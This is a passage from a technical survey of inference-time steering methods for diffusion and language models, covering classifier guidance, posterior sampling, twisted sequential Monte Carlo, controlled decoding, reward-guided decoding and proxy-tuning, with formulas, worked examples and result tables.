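| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
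| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The best GAN in the comparison had an FID of 6.95. Dhariwal and Nichol explain that scaling the classifier's gradient by s corresponds to raising its probability to the power s, which gives a tilted distribution with β = 1/s. A larger scale makes images more realistic and less varied, as expected from a smaller β.

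For noisy images, that correspondence is only approximate. Suppose one noisy image will become either a perfect corgi or a perfect cat, with equal probability, and another will certainly become an animal that the classifier rates as 50% corgi. A noise-aware classifier gives both images 0.5, so scaled guidance treats them the same. But with s = 10, the tilted distribution favours the first by about 500 to 1, because the average of 1¹⁰ and 0¹⁰ is 0.5, while 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001.

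Dhariwal and Nichol trace the method to Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, who introduced diffusion models in 2015, and to Song and colleagues, who had used a classifier to guide a diffusion model on small images. The idea is therefore older than any of the text-steering methods in the previous section.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) then removed the classifier. Ho and Salimans trained a diffusion model to work both with and without the label and mixed its two score estimates. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log p(c | xₜ), so together they define an implicit classifier, just as an aligned language model and its base define an implicit reward. The method became standard in image generation, and researchers later applied it to text. The developer must choose the type of condition before training.

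### Tweedie's formula and its blind spot

Training a noise-aware classifier for every new purpose is expensive, and most existing image networks were trained only on clean images. One alternative is to apply an ordinary network to the diffusion model's prediction of the clean image. The justification is Tweedie's formula, a statistical result that uses the score to calculate the average clean image for a given noisy one.

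Given a clean image x₀, the noisy image xₜ follows a bell curve with centre √aₜ · x₀ and variance 1 − aₜ. The gradient of that curve's logarithm is (√aₜ · x₀ − xₜ) / (1 − aₜ). The score of the noisy images is the average of this quantity over all clean images that could lie behind xₜ. Solving for the average of x₀ gives

E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + (1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(xₜ)) / √aₜ

Replacing the score with −ε̂ / √(1 − aₜ) turns this into the formula for the predicted clean sample x̂₀ from the first section.

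Guidance requires the average of p(c | x₀) over the possible clean images, but this shortcut computes p(c | x̂₀), the probability for the average of those images. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that the two agree in general only if p(c | x₀) is linear in x₀. Otherwise, the error depends on how the possible clean images are distributed.

A one-pixel example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the pixel is always black (−1) or white (+1), with equal chances, and the reward is 1 − x², which is highest for grey. Every finished image gets a reward of 0, so the correct value is 0 at every noise level. For a noisy pixel with value 0.5 at high noise (aₜ = 0.1), the predicted clean sample is 0.17 and its reward is 0.97. At aₜ = 0.5, the prediction is 0.61 and the reward is 0.63. The prediction comes close to 1, and the reward close to 0, only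 at low noise (aₜ = 0.9). Until then, the gradient pushes the pixel towards grey, which the model never produces.

### Guidance from measurements and off-the-shelf networks

Chung and colleagues built diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) on this shortcut in September 2022. They wanted to reconstruct images from indirect or damaged measurements, such as blurred photographs. In these problems, a known operation A turns the true image into a measurement, c = A(x₀) + noise. At each denoising step, DPS does the following:

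1. It computes the predicted clean sample x̂₀.
2. It applies A to x̂₀ and computes the squared difference from the actual measurement.
3. It works backwards through A and the diffusion network to find how xₜ should change to reduce that difference.
4. It takes an ordinary denoising step and shifts the result in that direction.

In theory, the variance of the measurement noise determines the size of the shift. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) points out that Chung and colleagues replaced this variance with a step size that users must tune for each problem.

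Burns and Fridovich-Keil tested DPS on simple problems where they knew the exact score, so errors could not come from a badly trained network. When they could not compute the exact answer, they got a reference answer by replacing the distribution of images with a finite set of samples, for which the correct distribution at every noise level is a weighted sum of bell curves. DPS gave the measurement too much or too little weight partway through sampling, depending on the step size. Some outputs were plausible images that contradicted the measurement, and others fitted the measurement but were implausible. This happened when the base model could produce several distinct types of image, even if the measurement was linear and left only one correct type. More elaborate approximations that account for the spread of clean images also failed, often by settling on one type too early.

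Harder measurements make the problem worse. Phase retrieval means recovering an image from the strengths of its spatial frequencies without their phases. *Noise-Adaptive Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems Without Task-Specific Tuning* (2026) tested DPS on this task with photographs of faces, and most runs settled on a wrong solution.

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, extended the approach from measurements to ordinary image-recognition networks. They guided Stable Diffusion with CLIP, a face recogniser, an object detector and a network that outlines objects, without retraining any of them. Their basic step subtracts a multiple of the gradient of the reward at x̂₀ from the predicted noise. They added two refinements:

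- **Backward guidance** improves x̂₀ directly by several steps of gradient ascent on the reward. If the total change is Δ, the program subtracts √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) · Δ from the predicted noise. Each gradient step costs less because it doesn't pass through the diffusion network.
- **Self-recurrence** adds noise back after a denoising step and repeats the step, up to ten times in their experiments. This gives the model a chance to repair artefacts that the guidance has introduced.

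The evidence is mostly sample images, which closely follow the requested outlines, faces and object positions. With CLIP guidance, a model trained only on ImageNet photographs could produce pictures in art styles far from its training data. But the method needed separate tuning for each network, with guidance strengths ranging from 6 for matching an artistic style to 20,000 for faces.

### Correcting guidance with particles

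*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) introduced the twisted diffusion sampler (TDS), which uses these approximations but still samples from the right distribution. TDS is a form of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which runs several partial outputs, called particles, side by side, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the rest.

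The simplest version would run the base model K times and weight each finished image by p(c | x₀). Like best-of-N, it wastes most of its samples when suitable images are rare, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the base model. *Conditioning diffusion models by explicit forward-backward bridging* (2024) notes that statisticians already knew this kind of last-step correction was inefficient.

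TDS instead guides every particle and corrects the weights along the way. Let v(xₜ) = p(c | x̂₀) be the approximate value of a noisy image. The algorithm draws K starting noises and weights each by its value. Then, at each denoising step, it draws K particles from the current set in proportion to their weights, moves each with a guided step, and computes a new weight:

weight = [p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / p_guided(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)] · [v(xₜ₋₁) / v(xₜ)]

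The first ratio lowers the weight of moves that guidance makes more likely than the base model does, and the second raises the weight of moves that increase the estimated value. When the weights along a path are multiplied, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the exact p(c | x₀) of the finished image. Errors in the early estimates therefore waste particles but do not change the target. Weighting the starting noises also provides the tilt they need, which guidance alone omits.

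Wu and colleagues prove that the result converges to the correct distribution as the number of particles, K, grows, under mild conditions that don't require the value estimates to be accurate. A single particle would be enough if the estimates were perfect, but otherwise it amounts to ordinary guidance.

In two-dimensional tests with known answers, the squared error of TDS fell in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of particles, while the error of ordinary guidance stayed the same however many samples were drawn. On handwritten digits, most images that ordinary guidance produced for the label "7" didn't look like a 7, while TDS with 64 particles was almost always correct. The same classifier was used to steer the sampling and measure accuracy, so this accuracy could partly reflect over-optimisation. Weighting the guided samples without repeatedly copying and dropping them did about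 as well on this task, which suggests that most of the gain there came from the weights.

A more demanding test, on proteins, is to design a stable structure around a small fragment that gives the protein its function. TDS used eight particles to steer FrameDiff, a model not trained for this task. TDS and RFdiffusion, a leading model trained for the task, each had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 benchmark problems, and both failed on the other two. TDS did better on small structures and RFdiffusion on large ones.

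Wu and colleagues released TDS in June 2023, the same month that Lew and colleagues posted an SMC method for language models. Zhao and colleagues did not post a twisted version for language models until April 2024, so TDS cannot have come from it. Wu and colleagues credit the statistics literature for twisting and refer readers to a text on SMC co-written by Naesseth, a member of their team. They also mention SMC-Diff, an earlier SMC sampler for diffusion models that could only fill in missing parts of an output.

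### The need for gradients

Most of these steering methods needed a reward with a gradient, which excludes many physics simulators and any scoring service that returns only a number. The face detector that Bansal and colleagues used had no usable gradient, so they treated its crop as fixed and followed the gradient of the recognition network alone. MCGdiff, an SMC method that Cardoso and colleagues released in August 2023, does not need gradients of the diffusion network but handles only linear measurements. Gradient-free search for general rewards became a major topic in diffusion research from 2024.

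Gradients also require a lot of computation. DPS, TDS and the basic form of universal guidance all make a backward pass through the diffusion network at every step. TDS does this for each particle, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of particles, K.

Researchers also used these methods for different targets, mostly to match a label, a measurement or a fragment of a protein rather than to satisfy human preferences. In those problems, Bayes' rule gives the reward, log p(c | x₀), and sets β to 1, although users often changed the strength afterwards. A human-preference reward fits the same equations, but nothing in the problem determines β, so the developer has to choose it.

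## Scoring unfinished text with a value function, 2023 and 2024

Language models provide no preview of the finished answer, so steering text towards human preferences requires another way to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out. In October 2023, Mudgal and colleagues at Google trained a network to make that prediction. They called the network a prefix scorer and the method controlled decoding.

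### Predicting the reward of an unfinished answer

The prefix scorer estimates the expected reward U(s) of an unfinished answer s, which is the average reward over the base model's completions of s. The reward comes only at the end of an answer.

Suppose the program picks the next token z from a distribution π instead of the base model's distribution p. Mudgal and colleagues judge π by

J(π) = Σ π(z) · U(s + z) − U(s) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

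with the sum running over the vocabulary. The first two terms are the expected gain from using π for this token, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. The base model's own advantage is zero, because U(s) is already the average of U(s + z) over its next tokens. The last term charges for departing from the base model on this one token. The rearrangement that produced the tilted distribution works here too, and gives the best choice as

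π(z) = p(z) · exp(U(s + z)/β) / Σ p(z′) · exp(U(s + z′)/β)

This sum has one term for each token in the vocabulary, so a program can compute it, whereas the corresponding sum for whole answers was infeasible.

Mudgal and colleagues trained the scorer in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts Yang and Klein's method. The base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and every fragment of an answer is labelled with the whole answer's reward. The scorer learns to minimise the squared error between its predictions and these labels. A single label can be far from the fragment's true value, U(s), because the same fragment could have ended well or badly. But the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average reward, which is U(s). Under some technical assumptions, this training converges to the same solution as training on the true values, provided that the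 base model wrote the answers.

The second way, CD-Q, uses the scorer's own predictions one token later as labels. The label for s is the average of the predicted U(s + z) over possible next tokens z, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only finished answers get their actual reward as the label, so accurate values spread backwards from the ends of answers. The idea comes from the deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. CD-Q can learn from answers the base model did not write, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities to compute the labels.

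### Choosing tokens or whole blocks

The simplest way to use the scorer is to apply the formula above to every token, which takes one call to the scorer each time. The other way is blockwise selection:

1. The base model writes N alternative continuations, each M tokens long.
2. The scorer rates the N resulting fragments, and the program keeps the best one.
3. The program repeats this from the fragment it kept, until it keeps a block that ends the answer.

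If a block is as long as the whole answer, this method is the same as best-of-N. With shorter blocks, it generates about as much text as best-of-N for the same N, but it can show the user the first M tokens after a single round, while best-of-N can't show anything until all N answers are complete. CoDe, a later method for diffusion models, applies the same idea to blocks of denoising steps.

Blockwise selection can also work with a smaller N. Suppose an answer consists of three blocks, each with an independent one-in-four chance of being good, and the scorer always recognises a good block. A complete answer has a 1-in-64 chance of being good throughout, so best-of-50 finds one 54% of the time. Blockwise selection with six candidates per round finds a good block 82% of the time in each round and succeeds in all three rounds 56% of the time, while generating about an eighth as much text.

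Blockwise selection doesn't keep the steered model closer to the base model. Mudgal and colleagues bound its KL divergence by the best-of-N formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, multiplied by the number of blocks. With three blocks and N = 6, the bound is 2.88, almost the same as the 2.93 for best-of-50.

### Controlled decoding in practice

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. They compared controlled decoding with best-of-N and three fine-tuning methods: DPO, its variant IPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

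Mudgal and colleagues first tried to make replies in Reddit conversations longer. The reward was the logarithm of the reply's length, which a program can measure exactly, so there was no reward model to exploit. Blockwise selection with CD-Q and N = 6 reached almost the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim of equal reward with up to ten times fewer candidates. Both methods had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the fine-tuned models, and even token-by-token steering did better than DPO and IPO. Blockwise selection with CD-FUDGE did much worse. Its length predictions were far noisier than CD-Q's, which the researchers suspect was the reason.

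The advantage over best-of-N did not extend to two tasks based on human preferences, which a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged in place of people. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, token-by-token steering improved little on the other methods. Blockwise selection improved on them substantially with either scorer, but neither version matched best-of-N. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-N.

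The prefix scorers were probably the weak point. Even with complete answers from the conversation data, the two scorers scored the one people preferred higher only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Shorter blocks also generally gave a worse trade-off, as expected if every extra decision is another chance for a scoring error. Mudgal and colleagues did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens because the efficiency advantage over best-of-N would disappear.

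The CD-Q scorer was also tested, without retraining, on base models it was not trained on. It performed on par with best-of-N on PaLM 2-S for the length task and on PaLM 2-XS for the conversations. The conversation result is a little odd, since the same scorer had fallen short of best-of-N on its original base model. All the models also came from one family, so the test gives little evidence about moving a scorer to another company's model. Still, it suggests that a developer could update the base model without training a new scorer each time.

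Two other experiments show the advantages of a separate scorer. Steering for helpfulness made replies longer, so Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty during generation. The penalty kept the length unchanged and required no new training, but it reduced helpfulness somewhat. They also applied the scorer to a model already fine-tuned with DPO. At a KL divergence of about 5, this combination with 8 candidates did as well as blockwise selection alone with 32.

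### Expected value and soft value

The scorer predicts the expected reward, but exact sampling from the tilted distribution requires the soft value. The two can rank unfinished answers differently. Suppose the base model is equally likely to start with a risky opening or a safe one. The risky opening leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the safe one always leads to a reward of 1. Both have an expected reward of 1, so the token-level rule chooses each opening half the time, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, the soft value is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43 for the risky opening and 1 for the safe one, so an exact sampler chooses the risky opening 61% of the time.

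Once the model has taken the risky opening, both rules pick the better ending 88% of the time. The overall expected reward is 1.38 under the token-level rule, with a KL divergence of 0.16, and 1.46 under exact sampling, with a KL divergence of 0.22. Lowering β until the token-level rule also has a KL divergence of 0.22 raises its reward to 1.43, still slightly below exact sampling.

The gap widens with stronger steering. With β = 0.25, the exact sampler chooses the risky opening 96% of the time, and its expected reward approaches 2 as β shrinks towards zero. The token-level rule's expected reward never exceeds 1.5, because it chooses the safe opening half the time.

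Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, attribute the difference to an inconsistency in controlled decoding, which scores each token as though the unsteered base model would write the rest, even though steering will continue. The soft value accounts for the later steering, including the KL divergence it will add. Zhao and colleagues add that always keeping the highest-scoring block does not sample from the tilted distribution either. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that blockwise selection was not designed to sample from that distribution, and defend it by its results.

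The expected value has the practical advantage of not depending on β, so one trained scorer works at every strength of steering. A soft value normally has to be learned separately for each β, although Zhao and colleagues suggest a network that takes β as an input. The soft value can also be learned by training on exp(reward/β) instead of the reward, then multiplying the base model's probabilities directly by the prediction. But those labels can vary enormously. In the example with β = 0.25, the two endings of the risky opening would have labels of 1 and 2,981.

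### Reward models applied to partial text

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, did without a value function. The name stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, and the method applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. At each step, the program takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each one to the text, and has the reward model score the k results. It then computes

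score(z) = log p(z | s) + r(s + z)/β

and either takes the token with the highest score or samples in proportion to exp(score). This is the token-level rule of controlled decoding with the reward of the fragment in place of its expected final reward.

Khanov and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic conversations with LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta that they fine-tuned on the preferred answers. With k = 10, average reward was 19.56% higher than when the program always took the most probable token. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 300 prompts and rated the ARGS answer at least as good 64.33% of the time. Against ordinary sampling from the most probable tokens, the figure was only 54.33%, which is close to no difference because ties count in favour of ARGS. The reward result is also weaker than it looks, because they used the same reward model to steer the text and to measure the improvement.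 Average reward started to fall when they gave the reward model too much weight, which they suggest may come from favouring short-term rewards.

The extra computation was moderate. With a 2.7-billion-parameter base model and a smaller reward model, an answer took 1.9 times as long to generate.

The objection to ARGS is that reward models are not trained to score fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual training, which compares only complete answers, does not determine how a reward model scores fragments. Two reward models that give the same scores to all complete answers fit the data equally well, however much their scores for fragments differ. One such model could score every fragment zero until the last token. ARGS would then follow the base model until the final token, when steering is too late to matter.

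Rashid and colleagues proposed PARGS, which trains the reward model on fragments as well. It labels the first 10 tokens of the answer people preferred as better than the first 10 tokens of the other answer, and does the same for other lengths. Any single label may be meaningless, since two answers can begin identically. With unlimited data, however, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that people prefer an answer starting with the first fragment to one starting with the second. Rashid and colleagues concede that PARGS doesn't sample from the tilted distribution for whole answers, but they accept this in exchange for a rule that takes little compute.

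The table shows average rewards from their experiments, measured by a separate reward model. The base models were GPT-2 Large for summaries, Llama 2 7B for the Anthropic conversations, and Zephyr 7B for UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Summaries | Conversations | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
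| Controlled decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO (fine-tuned) | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

The theorem describes what can happen, but the results in the table suggest that the problem is less severe in practice. ARGS clearly improved the summaries, so its reward model must have learned something about fragments even though it was never trained on them. Training on fragments helped further, though on the conversations the difference between ARGS and PARGS was well within the margin of error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to controlled decoding, because Rashid and colleagues did not test blockwise selection with CD-Q, the version that had done best on reply length.

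Best-of-10 beat every steering method by a wide margin on the two tasks with larger models, and GPT-4 also judged its answers better than those of PARGS. The steering methods use much less computation on those tasks. With Llama 2 7B and a far smaller reward model, Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS adds about half the base model's computation per token, while best-of-10 adds nine times as much as the base model uses. Speculative rejection, another method from 2024, also scores unfinished text, but does so to stop weak best-of-N candidates early.

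### Sequential Monte Carlo for text

All these methods commit to a token or a block as soon as they score it. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can recover from some bad choices because it keeps several partial answers, or particles, at once. The twisted diffusion sampler also uses SMC. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, used SMC to enforce constraints on text.

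In one of their examples, LLaMA has to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. If the sampler simply forbids every token that would break the rule, the model writes "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and gets stuck, because "mortg" is within the limit but has no acceptable ending. Lew and colleagues also multiply each particle's weight by the total probability that the base model gave to the permitted tokens. If that total were 1% after "mortg", the particle's weight would fall to a hundredth of its previous value, and the next round of selection would almost certainly drop it. Their sampler produced a continuation that began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

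They contrast this with beam search, a standard method that also keeps several partial texts but looks for the most probable one. A wide beam search completed the sentence with "no" and stopped. That answer has a probability of only about 8 in a million, but any particular long sentence is even less probable. Lew and colleagues say their method needs about as much computation as beam search, partly because particles with the same beginning can share some of it.

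Their weights depend on the text so far or on the next few tokens. This is enough for a limit on word length, but a reward that arrives only at the end gives no guidance along the way. Zhao and colleagues supplied the missing foresight in April 2024 by training a value function for SMC. Statisticians call this a twist function, and Zhao and colleagues describe twisted SMC as already well known. For an unfinished text s, the ideal twist ψ(s) is exp(V(s)/β), where V is the soft value. If q is the distribution from which the program draws the next token, each particle gets the weight

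weight = [p(z | s) / q(z | s)] · [ψ(s + z) / ψ(s)]

This weight has the same form as the one in the twisted diffusion sampler. It corrects errors in the learned twists in the same way, because the exact exp(reward/β) replaces ψ(s + z) at the last token.

With text, unlike with images, the program can evaluate ψ for every token in the vocabulary and draw the next one from p(z | s) · ψ(s + z), rescaled to add up to 1. The weight is then the average of ψ(s + z) under the base model, divided by ψ(s). It doesn't depend on which token the program drew, and it always equals 1 if the twists are perfect.

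Zhao and colleagues train the twists on two sets of fragments. The first comes from answers drawn from the target distribution or an approximation to it, and the second comes from the distribution that the current twists define. Training raises ψ on the first set and lowers it on the second until the two distributions match at every fragment length.

Their hardest test was to find rare bad behaviour. A small model trained on children's stories had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with a story that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Sampling from the model alone can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. SMC with learned twists came close to exact sampling even when the base model proposed the tokens, but it needed many particles. Using the twists to guide the choice of tokens reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude. With this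 guidance, copying and dropping particles neither helped nor hurt, so the gain came more from the value function than from the particles.

Zhao and colleagues could also measure how far each sampler was from its target, which most papers on steering do not attempt. The table shows the KL divergence of single answers from the target distribution, without selection among particles, for three tasks: toxic stories, one-star product reviews, and text that must lead into a given continuation. Lower is better. PPO and the distributional policy gradient (DPG) train a sampler directly, without learning twists for SMC.

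| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Leading into a continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.4 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.3 |

No method was best on every task, but contrastive training beat FUDGE's training on all of them by a factor of nearly two or more. Both methods try to learn the soft value in these tests, so the difference comes from how well each learns it. The models were tiny by 2024 standards, and the targets were a classifier's output or a fixed continuation, not human preferences.

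### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, can also prevent hasty choices by looking further ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, rates new branches with a value function, extends the promising ones, and uses what it finds deeper in the tree to revise its estimates of the first tokens. In the earlier example, the risky and safe openings look equally good at first, but searching one step deeper would find the ending with a reward of 2.

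In 2022, Chaffin and colleagues guided a tree search with a classifier. Zhao and colleagues note that a year later Liu and colleagues used the value estimates that PPO produces during training, so aligning the model also produced the scorer. Mudgal and colleagues describe their method as a tree search with a depth of one, and say that a deeper search would take too much computation with a large model.

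### Value-guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Later papers kept the token-level rule and mostly changed the score or the procedure around it. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives a fragment the reward of its best possible completion. Training forces a fragment's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, so the network learns to estimate that reward without generating completions. In the example, the risky opening would score 2 and the safe one 1. This score is the limit of the soft value as β approaches zero. Its drawback is that an opening with one excellent but extremely unlikely ending scores as highly as an opening that always ends that well.

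By 2026, controlled decoding had become a standard starting point. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses controlled decoding's value function and, like ARGS, scores only the most probable next tokens to avoid evaluating the whole vocabulary. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) groups controlled decoding with ARGS and lets the user choose between them. It adds a way to set the balance between reward and safety, which developers otherwise tune by hand, and to pass the combined score to any decoder of this kind. Work on SMC also continued, for instance in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025).

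Two difficulties from 2023 still influenced new methods. First, selection depends on the base model to produce good candidates. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason to return to gradients. Second, a scorer is needed that can evaluate unfinished text. Transfer Q*, a 2024 method, avoids training one by estimating an unfinished answer's value from how an already aligned model would complete it.

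## Moving alignment from one language model to another, 2021 to 2025

Training a value function takes time and data, and a new reward usually requires a new value function. Anyone who can run both an aligned model and its base model can compute a score for every token, called the implicit reward, without further training. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers found three uses for existing aligned models. They applied the change that alignment had made in a small model to a larger one, used a model aligned with one reward to pursue a different reward, and adjusted how strongly a model was aligned without retraining it.

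### Experts and anti-experts

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-2 on online comments, an "expert" on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had. Both could be smaller than the model they steered.

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. DExperts changes the logits first:

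steered logits = base logits + strength · (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so at strength 1 the method multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. By Bayes' rule, this ratio over a whole text is proportional to the odds that the text came from the non-toxic comments.

Liu and colleagues used a strength of 2 and drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Plain GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, compared with 13% for DExperts. The expert alone did so for 46%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two models. Training on about 650 comments, which took three minutes, was enough to match the best earlier method.

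The researchers also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The failure rate fell from 52% to 11%, although the expert and anti-expert came from a different model.

### Adding a small model's tuning to a large one

In October 2023, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), reached nearly the same formula from the theory of implicit rewards. Any fine-tuned model q with base p can be written as p · exp(log(q/p)). That makes it the tilted distribution for the reward log(q/p) with β = 1, whatever method its developers used to train it. The base model and the reward are now separate factors, which can come from models of different sizes. Emulated fine-tuning takes the base from a large model P and the reward from a small pair:

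log π(z | s) = log P(z | s) + log q(z | s) − log p(z | s) + constant

Here s is the text so far and z is a possible next token.

One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large base model gives a high probability to the right city but also to the year of his birth, because it has not learned to answer the question asked. The small tuned model names a place, but the wrong one. Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by the small base model's leaves mainly the preference for places over years, and applying that preference to the large base model produces the right city.

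Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large base model with a small pair gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small one. Combining a small base model with a large pair mainly improved helpfulness. These results support the common view that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and learn how to respond in fine-tuning. The factual scores are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

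Each token takes one pass through the large model and one through each of two small models. The small tuned model can draft several tokens for the other two to check in parallel, which made generation nearly 2.5 times faster without changing the output.

Three months later, *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the same formula on more tasks. Alisa Liu had also led the DExperts work, and the paper presents its method, proxy-tuning, as an application of DExperts. The table shows results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, steered by the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its base. Higher scores are better, except for toxicity.

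| Model | Instructions (win rate, %) | Arithmetic (%) | Toxic outputs (%) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | TruthfulQA, written answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model, but the small tuned model alone closed about 76%. The untuned model barely follows instructions, so almost any chat model does much better. Arithmetic is a better test of the method. Adding the large model to the small tuned one raised accuracy from 23% to 32%, well short of the 52% from direct tuning. Proxy-tuning did better than direct tuning on the written TruthfulQA answers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign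 that steering may preserve knowledge that changing the weights damages.

### Letting the small pair choose

The same log-ratio can also be used for search. As Rafailov and colleagues had shown, the sum of a pair's token log-ratios tracks the change in soft value, so it can rank unfinished answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use it as follows:

1. The large model extends each of W partial answers in K different ways, by L tokens each time.
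2. The small pair scores each of the W · K longer texts by its log-probability under the tuned model minus that under the untuned one.
3. The program keeps the W texts with the highest scores and repeats. Once they are all complete, it returns the best.

With W = 1, the method is the same as blockwise selection in controlled decoding, with the implicit reward as the value function. It doesn't use the large model's probabilities, so it works with a commercial API that returns only text. The large and small models can have different vocabularies, because the program can retokenize the text before scoring it.

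Zhou and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own, and the win rate is corrected for length. Guidance from existing 7-billion-parameter pairs, such as Zephyr and its untuned version, raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small tuned models had win rates of only about 10%, but they could still help because they only had to rank the large model's drafts, not write better ones. The gains are modest, and GPT-4 Turbo both supplied the competing answers and judged the comparisons. But best-of-N with the same pair and the same number of samples improved the large models little, if at all.

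In an easier test, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each steered models with up to 8 billion. Search beat emulated fine-tuning at writing summaries, but not at making film reviews positive when emulated fine-tuning used its best strength setting. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing a few words is enough to make a review positive, while a good summary depends on longer passages.

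*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches. It used implicit rewards to adjust single tokens and a value function trained as in FUDGE to choose between chunks, because each worked better than the other at that task in the paper's tests. The AlpacaEval win rate of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct rose from 25.6% to 33.8%. The method requires running three extra networks alongside the large model.

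Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, replaced the pair with a single small language model g, which they trained on human comparisons so that its log-probability for an answer serves as the reward. The rule for the next token is

log π(z | s) = log p(z | s) + log g(z | s) / β + constant

They report that the method matched DPO and that a 7-billion-parameter g could guide a 70-billion-parameter model. They also prove that this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

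The proof applies to whole answers, but the rule is applied token by token. In the running example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and A and C begin with "Yes". With β = 1, the g that represents these rewards exactly gives "Yes" a probability of 0.76, because two of the three answers, including the best one, begin with it. The token rule then raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.70 to 0.88, although the tilted distribution lowers it to 0.62.

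### Using a model aligned with another reward

Controlled decoding values an unfinished answer by how the unsteered base model would complete it. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, let an aligned model complete it instead. Their direct form requires a model already aligned with the target reward. For each token, the program does the following:

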